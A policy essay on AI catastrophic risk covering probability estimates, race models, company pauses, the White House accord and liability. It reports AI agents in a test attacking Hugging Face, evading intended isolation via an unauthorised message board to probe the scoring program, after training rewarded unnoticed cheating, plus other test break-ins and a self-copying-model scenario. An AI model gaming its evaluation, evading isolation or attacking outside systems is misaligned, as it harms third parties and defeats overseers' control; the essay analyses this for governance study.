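Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of these estimates altogether in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that past events, such as technological revolutions and accidents with mass deaths, cannot supply a frequency because none of them bears on the central unknowns of whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control over it. There is also no tested theory for calculating the probability, as there is for an asteroid's path. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers lack the justification that legitimate policy needs.

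The online essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* uses Bayes' rule to explain the contrast between AI and asteroids. Under this rule, new evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by a ratio, which measures how much better one predicted the evidence than the other. Astronomers can collect enough relevant data to reach nearly the same estimate wherever they started, but this may not be true of AI. Suppose one theory predicts that AI systems will deceive people and then destroy them, and another that institutions will keep AI safe. If both theories predict exactly the world we see today, the ratio is 1, and everyone keeps their original opinion.

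Real theories are rarely so evenly matched. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Anyone who had expected such systems to stay within the limits people set for them should have been more surprised than a pessimist. This is weak evidence about extinction, since a break-in is far less serious, but the likelihood ratio is not exactly 1. The argument explains why experts who look at the same facts can still disagree widely, but it does not prove that no future facts could bring them to agree.

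Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, which in practice often means making society more resilient. A reader of their blog, AI Snake Oil, accepted this but asked whether the policies shouldn't also do good on balance if the risk is high. The question exposes a gap in their position, because a government that adopts only measures it would want anyway is in effect acting on the low estimates, even if it never states one.

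One way to narrow the dispute is to start from a particular decision. In a comment on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher proposes first working out how high the probability must be to change that decision. It is then enough to judge whether the probability is above or below that threshold.

If a measure removes a tenth of the risk of extinction and costs 1 percent of a year's US GDP, about $310 billion, it breaks even at a total risk of roughly 0.1 percent. This values the lives of 330 million Americans at $10 million each, or $3,300 trillion in total, and leaves discounting aside. The experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent both justify the measure. If it costs 10 percent of GDP, the break-even risk rises to about 0.9 percent, and only the experts' estimate justifies it. The dispute over probabilities can therefore determine whether expensive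 measures are justified without affecting the case for cheap ones. Policymakers would still need to know that the measure removes a tenth of the risk, and another reader of AI Snake Oil pointed out that p(doom), the popular name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, does not measure what a policy would achieve.

### Looking at pathways instead

A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal proposes dropping p(doom) and asking how a catastrophe would happen. Its two writers have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental apocalypse. They think new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the remedies are less sweeping than either those who are alarmed or their critics suppose.

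Their main example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, which tried to refute various extinction scenarios. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. It found extinction through climate manipulation plausible, because an AI might secretly produce enormous amounts of potent greenhouse gases. The two writers ask why an AI that could take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. The inconsistency is real, but it doesn't necessarily support their argument, since it could equally mean that RAND dismissed the nuclear scenario too quickly.

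They also argue that every prominent incident so far has involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, and earlier training had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment, meaning AI that acts against what people want, in commercial products with reasonable safeguards. This is a good reason not to treat the incidents as early signs of extinction. But the agents attacked a real company from inside a test, which is less reassuring about the developers. If testing can harm outsiders, rules that cover only finished products apply too late to prevent that harm.

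The essay's position is closer to the weak form of the institutional claim than its tone suggests. It accepts that AI brings real risks that governments need to account for, and it calls an AI-enabled nuclear war unthinkable even if some people would survive it. It objects to the attention that extinction draws away from more plausible disasters.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply the pathway method to extinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and decline to give a probability. In one pathway, a dangerous AI process has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, there is a catastrophe across civilisation, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence, since proof that AI could cause severe disruption does not show that scattered populations would be unable to survive it. In another pathway, there is no sudden disaster, but people hand over more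 and more decisions to AI until they can no longer realistically take them back.

People can break the question about institutions into parts and examine each separately. A rule that helps someone stop a spreading failure may do nothing about gradual dependence, and vice versa. Blocking an essential step on one path lowers the risk from that path, but other paths may remain open.

The method's weakness is that it covers only the pathways somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that many risks from frontier AI are unanticipated as well as unobserved. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, and propose systematically inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios alongside quantitative analysis. The Breakthrough writers' maxim that new risks look like old ones is an inference of this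 kind. It has often been right, but it would fail for an unprecedented danger.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Another difficulty is that expected value reasoning seems to justify extreme sacrifices for even a tiny reduction in risk, if the possible loss is large enough. This problem worried Shulman and Thornley, and philosophers call such reasoning fanatical.

In a famous example from a 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would then save a hundred million lives on average. On that arithmetic, an effect on humanity's survival far too small for anyone to detect could justify a policy that ruined millions of lives.

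Thorstad (2023) objects to the arithmetic itself in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to gain the whole benefit. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. A seemingly minute reduction in risk would therefore be an enormous achievement, and most of it would depend on people not yet born.

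Other dangers reduce the benefit further. If the total risk stays at 20 percent a century, humanity can expect only about four more full centuries, so removing one threat today saves far fewer future lives than Bostrom's figure implies. Thorstad applies this to a $250 billion programme that would cut existential risk from biology by 1 percent. In one published model, the programme cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. The cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the total risk is 20 percent a century and the programme works only in the present century.

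The correction is awkward for pessimists, because the more dangerous they think the future is, the less there is to gain by surviving the present. Ord can answer that the danger is temporary and that humanity could reach lasting security. But he expects international institutions to play a large part in achieving that. The astronomical benefits then depend on those institutions succeeding for thousands of centuries, so nobody can use the benefits to argue that creating the institutions is worth any sacrifice.

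Thorstad's objection does not apply to the more modest arguments. Shulman and Thornley base their case mostly on people alive today, and an estimate of 0.38 percent is not tiny by the standards of ordinary safety policy. Fanaticism becomes a problem when a particular policy has a tiny or unknown effect and its supporters justify it by the number of future lives.

Thorstad also mentions ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to gamble when the odds are unknown, as a reason against spending on existential risk. In the case of AI, this aversion could lead someone either to refuse to pay for safety measures of uncertain benefit or to object to a company building a technology of uncertain danger.

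### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve faster than researchers can establish their dangers. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't treat loss of control as imminent, and according to Axios, it found that today's systems cannot cause it.

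That finding can support either waiting or preparing. Starting before dangerous systems exist makes sense if a regulator needs years to hire specialists and gain powers. But if nobody yet knows what those systems will look like, the regulator may spend those years preparing for the wrong ones. This problem is smallest for measures that produce evidence, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and accident reports, because they are useful whichever side is right.

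AI researchers' preferences follow this pattern. Portfolio reports that 72 percent of respondents to the December 2024 survey favoured more research on AI safety. Asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Researchers in the field do not agree on slowing down, even though half of them see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster.

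### Cooperation when nobody knows the threshold

Several parties who have to act together face a problem that a single decision-maker does not. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put students in Germany into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, ten that cost 10 cents each and ten that cost €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost a further sum, which represented a climate catastrophe. The players could propose a target and pledge contributions beforehand, but neither was binding.

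| What the players knew | Chips needed | Loss for each player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 150 | €15 | Most groups avoided catastrophe |
| Threshold only | 150 | Between €10 and €20 | Most groups avoided catastrophe |
| Loss only | Between 100 and 200 | €15 | Cooperation collapsed |
| Neither | Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | Cooperation collapsed |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold severely undermined cooperation. When the group knows it needs exactly 150 chips and each player has promised 15, anyone who holds back saves a few euros but loses €15 because the group then misses the threshold, so keeping the promise is in each player's interest as long as the others keep theirs.

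If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 only lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This is worth 15 cents to the player who buys it, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays. A player therefore spends €1 on each of the more expensive chips to get back 20 cents. The ten players together get back €2, so the group should still buy every chip it can, but uncertainty about the threshold has removed the individual's reason to buy the expensive ones.

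Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), tested narrower ranges and found a sharp dividing line. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the uncertainty was below that line and almost always failed when it was above. With the payoffs above, the line should fall where the possible thresholds span about 16 chips, because each chip then lowers the risk enough to justify its cost to the player who buys it. Better science may therefore not improve cooperation for a long time, then improve it greatly once the uncertainty falls below the line.

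Deep uncertainty can thus raise the need for cooperation while making it harder to achieve. A government that cannot rule out disaster has good reason to want every developer to be careful. But a developer that doesn't know which advance would be dangerous can tell itself that its next model is unlikely to cause the disaster. A penalty would change that calculation, even though a target that everyone endorses does not. In the game, a fine of more than 80 cents for each expensive chip withheld would have made contributing worthwhile, but the players would first have had to agree on someone to collect it.

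Experiments in which groups of students play for a few euros are weak evidence about how AI companies and governments will behave. The reasoning about payoffs applies to them better than the students' failure rate does. Frontier AI developers are few, deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others release, which may make cooperation easier for them than it was for the students.

Other differences make AI harder. The students knew that a catastrophe would follow if their contributions fell far enough below 200 chips, while many AI developers doubt that there is a catastrophe to avoid. Contributions in the game also added up, so a generous player could make up for a mean one, whereas one careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster with AI. A student who held back saved at most €11, but a developer that carries on while its rivals stop could win their customers.

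## Competition between developers and voluntary restraint

A developer that fears losing to a careless rival may skip safety work it would otherwise have done. If its rivals reason the same way, they all take more risk than any of them wanted. This is called a race dynamic. In 2026 several frontier developers promised restraint while their competitors were only a few months behind, so their conduct can now be compared with what the theory predicts.

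### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's level of safety affects the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

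| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner, whoever it is, causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, se, each time the cut turns a loss into a win. The expected gain is ε × se/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster in the races it would have won anyway. Teams keep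 cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, they take every precaution.

More enmity between teams makes the race less safe, and so does having more teams. With ten teams, each team's own carelessness harms it in only one race out of ten, while skimping on safety gives it the same advantage as before. A larger µ makes the race safer because the outcome then depends more on skill.

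Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster at µ = 2, meaning that the capability gap between teams can be up to twice the advantage a team gains by dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
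| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 0.5 | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 23% | 45% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. When everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, which rises from no precautions when the two teams are level to full safety when Δ reaches e. At that level, the second team has nothing to gain by cutting its own safety further.

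In some cases, though, sharing information lowers the risk. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that know only their own capability face a 56 percent chance of disaster, which falls to 42 percent if they share that information. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and the same enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

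Armstrong and colleagues suggest mergers, trust-building, agreements to be safer than the equilibrium level, and research directions in which developers gain little from carelessness. They warn that secrecy about capabilities can make those agreements harder to reach.

The model assumes that a single winner takes everything and that precautions always slow a team down, but it doesn't always predict a race to the bottom. With five teams, µ = 2 and no information, every team chooses full safety if enmity is 0.4 or less. If the disaster is human extinction, an enmity near 1 means a team would find a rival's success almost as bad as everyone's death. Ordinary commercial rivalry shouldn't go that far. A company that understood the danger would need a stronger reason to gamble, such as a belief that its rival's victory would be a catastrophe. But companies may disagree about the danger, which is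 a separate problem.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even without competition, the most optimistic party can do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take a step that affects the rest, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates the step's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The person who takes a harmful step is the one who has overestimated its value most. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who has overvalued the item.

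If a step is harmful and each of N actors independently has probability q of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>. With q = 5 percent, this is about 40 percent for 10 actors and about 64 percent for 20. To reduce the chance to 5 percent with 10 actors, each would have to be wrong only about once in 200 decisions.

This calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent. AI developers use similar tests, read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If their errors coincided completely, the chance that at least one of ten developers would take the harmful step would be 5 percent, the same as for a single developer. If they all shared one judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be about 23 percent.

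Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also undermine one of the best remedies for it, the majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues propose. With ten independent judges who are each wrong 5 percent of the time, a majority would be wrong about three times in a million. If all ten make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 5 percent of the time. An industry-wide agreement about what is safe is therefore more reliable when the people behind it hold varied opinions, which is a reason to include people from outside the industry.

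The other remedies include sharing evidence, leaving the decision to one member, deferring to existing laws and demanding a wider margin before acting alone. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, each of four actors should act only if they estimate that the step is better than neutral by at least one standard deviation of the usual error. Deferring to national law can move the problem from individual actors to countries, since the most permissive country then decides. Bostrom and colleagues also cite a voluntary pause that worked, in which American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA. The moratorium held until attendees at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Those scientists had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

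The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If a step requires every member's consent, the most pessimistic member can block it even when it would help everybody, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Similarly, if a slowdown begins only when all developers have joined, one developer could block it by refusing to join.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support them. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A stronger answer for existential risk is that the historical record contains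 only mistakes that humanity survived. For example, one landowner's imported rabbits overran large parts of Australia, but people survived and could respond.

### Company safety policies

Frontier developers' main voluntary commitments are their published safety policies. Under these policies, a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and promises extra safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic calls its thresholds AI Safety Levels, OpenAI calls them High and Critical, and Google DeepMind calls them Critical Capability Levels. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) describes these policies as firm promises to halt work or withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing.

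Such a promise amounts to fixing s in advance, whatever rivals do. Anthropic gave up that position in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Mengesha describes a similar clause, which lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer crosses a capability threshold without them.

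In the race model, a leading developer takes the precautions its lead allows when its rivals' positions are public, and the rewritten rule is close to this. The old pledge is the clearest example in the 2026 record of a commitment giving way to competition.

A serious argument for the change is that a careful team can make things worse by dropping out, since disaster in the model depends only on the winner's safety. If the team would have won with s = 0.9 and the next team wins with s = 0.5, its withdrawal raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that the most confident company will be the one to go ahead.

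In June, Anthropic made another conditional pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argued that the company would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would always refuse. A pledge of this kind requires nothing of the company until every competitor has joined, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

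METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the roughly 1,200 agents in its test from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. More than half of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

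In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), treated the incident as a warning to the whole industry. He accepted that nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

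These break-ins are only weak evidence for a race dynamic, because a company with no competitors might have made the same errors. The companies' actions afterward are stronger evidence.

OpenAI paused some of its training, and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares models for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

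In September OpenAI paused training, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A second pause so soon suggests that the fixes made during the first were not enough, but it also means the company was willing to stop again.

These pauses refute a prediction made only months earlier. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, classed AI development as a structural coordination failure in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, and wrote that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize". However, each of these pauses followed a visible failure by the company's own systems, when carrying on could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and further break-ins. A company may stop out of self-interest in that situation. Voluntary restraint is harder to achieve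 when a danger has not yet caused any company public embarrassment.

### The staff letter and Amodei's three steps

In a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 signatories at the time. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

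The letter is useful evidence because its signatories work at the organizations making the decisions. It doesn't show that each of their employers would slow down if the others did. The letter asked for preparation, which is much easier to support than an actual delay, so signing it didn't test whether the signatories would stay committed under competitive pressure.

Amodei went further in September and called for companies to improve their models more slowly, though he said explicitly that he was not proposing to halt training. He thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, AI was helping to build its successors, and researchers had plenty to study in current models. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the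 risk.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

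Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

Evaluators are a sensible place to start. Game theorists have shown that rivals who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation, but one of the conditions Dasdan lists is that each can see what the others do. Evaluators could meet that condition by confirming that a company is taking its precautions. If they did so without telling competitors how far ahead the company is, they might also avoid a problem in the race model, where knowing one another's capabilities usually raises the danger.

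Companies cannot take the second step by themselves. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. He still wanted companies to start on voluntary standards because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had earlier proposed a form of coordination in which developers pause together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

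Governments were less receptive at first. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because all six companies signed, none had to move first, which is an advantage over a single company's policy. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that breaks it risks only embarrassment, and only if someone discovers the breach. After two months, it is too early to tell whether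 the accord has changed any company's behaviour.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The most interesting case is one that no accident prompted. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to use the model. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

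Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the lost time.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company decides when its own safety work is good enough to proceed. The article nevertheless accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share listing, where a false statement carries legal risk under securities law. That risk makes the prospectus the most credible evidence of the voluntary delay.

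He is less convinced that the delay was a sacrifice. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept competing for customers despite their restraint in training. Anthropic released new models on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day Amodei published the essay, though index funds also had to buy them that day. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a deal to offer its Astra and Sol 6.2 models to more developers, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

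Under another new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters, though he calls the 14 days an experiment, so caution about a new procedure may explain part of it. Still, a shorter wait is what the race model would predict from a company acting alone.

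### Whether restraint survived competition

The opposing reading of 2026 is that the theory was too pessimistic. OpenAI stopped training twice, and Anthropic postponed a model when nothing had gone wrong, though nobody had ordered them to. Amodei also said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. If so, the company gave up a competitive advantage for safety in the same period in which it weakened its written pledge. People who looked only at formal commitments would have missed this restraint.

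Amodei thinks this might spread through what he calls the Race to the Top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies soon take more interest in those practices. In the model's terms, some precautions then raise a team's score. The mechanism probably works for practices that recruits, customers or journalists can see.

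A company sets a more influential example when it leads, but Amodei acknowledges that leading also speeds up the field. The blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that by leading, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its safety standards are still far too low to justify this.

The pauses are also compatible with the race model, in which a leader can use its lead for safety. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was four months ahead, a six-week pause would use up more than a third of its lead and still leave it in front. A better test would be whether a company keeps its safeguards after a less careful rival overtakes it. In its February policy, Anthropic reserves the right not to do so, and the record to early December shows no company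 doing it.

How long developers hold back also matters. Amodei thought that extra time could greatly reduce the risk, but the low end of his range was one year, about nine times as long as six weeks. Others think that even a year or two would be far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks American companies could not slow down enough without an international agreement. Effective altruists disagree about whether to ask for a pause at all.

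Companies have shown restraint in practice more reliably than they have kept written promises. Companies stopped for weeks when their own systems misbehaved, and one did so without such a trigger. The old pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did was gone by February. Embedded evaluators are the most promising of the later commitments, because Anthropic began working with them without waiting for its rivals and they could make it possible to check other promises. Amodei concluded in November that only law could ensure widespread compliance. He has an interest in saying so, because a law would bind competitors to rules his company already follows, but his conclusion is also consistent with these events.

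### What separate policies leave uncovered

Even if every company kept its promises, some dangers would fall between them. Mengesha argues that safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what several organisations would do together after one. Each company sets its own triggers and sorts dangers into separate categories. He gives these examples of events that the policies do not plan for:

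- a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory;
- AI agents that commit crimes on a large scale;
- a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so that nobody knows how dangerous it is;
- serious psychological harm among vulnerable people who use a model for a long time.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates the gap. The agents attacked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on the 16th. OpenAI did not establish until the 20th that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). For a week, Hugging Face was dealing with an attack whose source OpenAI could have switched off. A faster or more destructive swarm would have left less time to find out who could stop it.

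Mengesha treats preparation for a shared emergency as another underfunded public good. He argues that companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because publishing the conditions that would trigger action would limit their freedom later. His paper does not measure how much preparation is missing, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size.

He proposes a public register of emergency plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do and what would trigger it. The authority running the register would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. Companies could post bonds they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

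The register would not require anyone to slow down, and Mengesha thinks openness could improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments. The register would still need a public authority to compare the plans, and the bonds would need someone with the power to decide that a company had broken its promise and keep its money.

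## Liability and insurance as alternatives to regulation

A company that holds back voluntarily pays for its own caution while everyone shares the benefit. Liability is meant to correct this by making the company pay for its carelessness. If a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would gain from every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented.

The main attraction of liability is that the government does not have to know which precautions work. Officials usually know less about a model than its developer does, and the technology may change before they finish writing a rule. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) calls this the pacing problem. For example, a rule requiring audits only for models above a certain size would miss a new design that is dangerous at a smaller size. A developer that has to pay for accidents must look for such dangers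 itself, and it can choose the cheapest remedy.

Insurers also have money at stake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a report led by a company that insures AI, describes how insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. Its safety mark became a test of whether equipment was insurable, and lawmakers later wrote the mark into law. The report partly credits insurers' inspectors with halving workplace injury rates in the United States between 1926 and 1945, but this fall came after the law had clarified employers' liability and made insurance compulsory.

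### Strict liability and the judgment-proof problem

Under ordinary negligence law, victims must show that a developer failed to take reasonable care, so a court must decide what reasonable care means for an unfamiliar technology. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The court must still establish that the AI caused the harm, but it doesn't have to judge the developer's precautions. Reti and Weil note in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) that AI developers are not automatically liable for all the harm their systems cause, so a general rule of strict liability would change the law.

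Suppose a developer's system has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer is worth $50 billion, it can lose no more than that in court, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million a year. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million a year and halves the risk. It prevents $500 million of expected harm but saves the developer only $25 million, so a developer that cares only about profit will not take it.

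Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages a court might award, so they do not deter it. It also has no financial reason to stop a $50 billion accident from growing into a $1 trillion one, because either would bankrupt it.

The largest AI developers are worth far more than $50 billion, but a disaster could cost more than $1 trillion. Friedman notes that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage. A company worth $1 trillion could in principle cover that damage, but it could cover only about 6 percent of the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States. The company would probably be worth much less by the time victims sued, because its share price depends on future profits that a disaster would put in doubt.

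### Punitive damages for near-disasters

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants a company that causes an accident to pay also for the disaster its conduct might have caused. Courts would impose this through punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

In the example, the developer escapes $950 million of expected liability a year. Suppose it also has a 10 percent chance each year of a small accident with the same cause as the possible disaster. A court could then add $9.5 billion to the damages for each small accident, which would add $950 million a year to the developer's expected liability. The developer can pay $9.5 billion, so it now has a reason to take the $200 million precaution if the precaution also halves the chance of a small accident.

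Extra awards for small accidents work only if such warnings are fairly common. If the chance of a small accident were 1 percent a year, the extra award would have to be $95 billion, which is more than the developer is worth.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, has other doubts:

- Such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process.
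- Small accidents that are related to the disaster might be hard to find.
- Courts would estimate the connection inconsistently and without much of the relevant information.
- Companies might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than precautions.

Damages based on the probability of a disaster are very hard to set, because experts' estimates of existential risk differ by far more than a factor of ten. A jury that put the probability at 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent would award ten times as much and bankrupt the company over a small accident.

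### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

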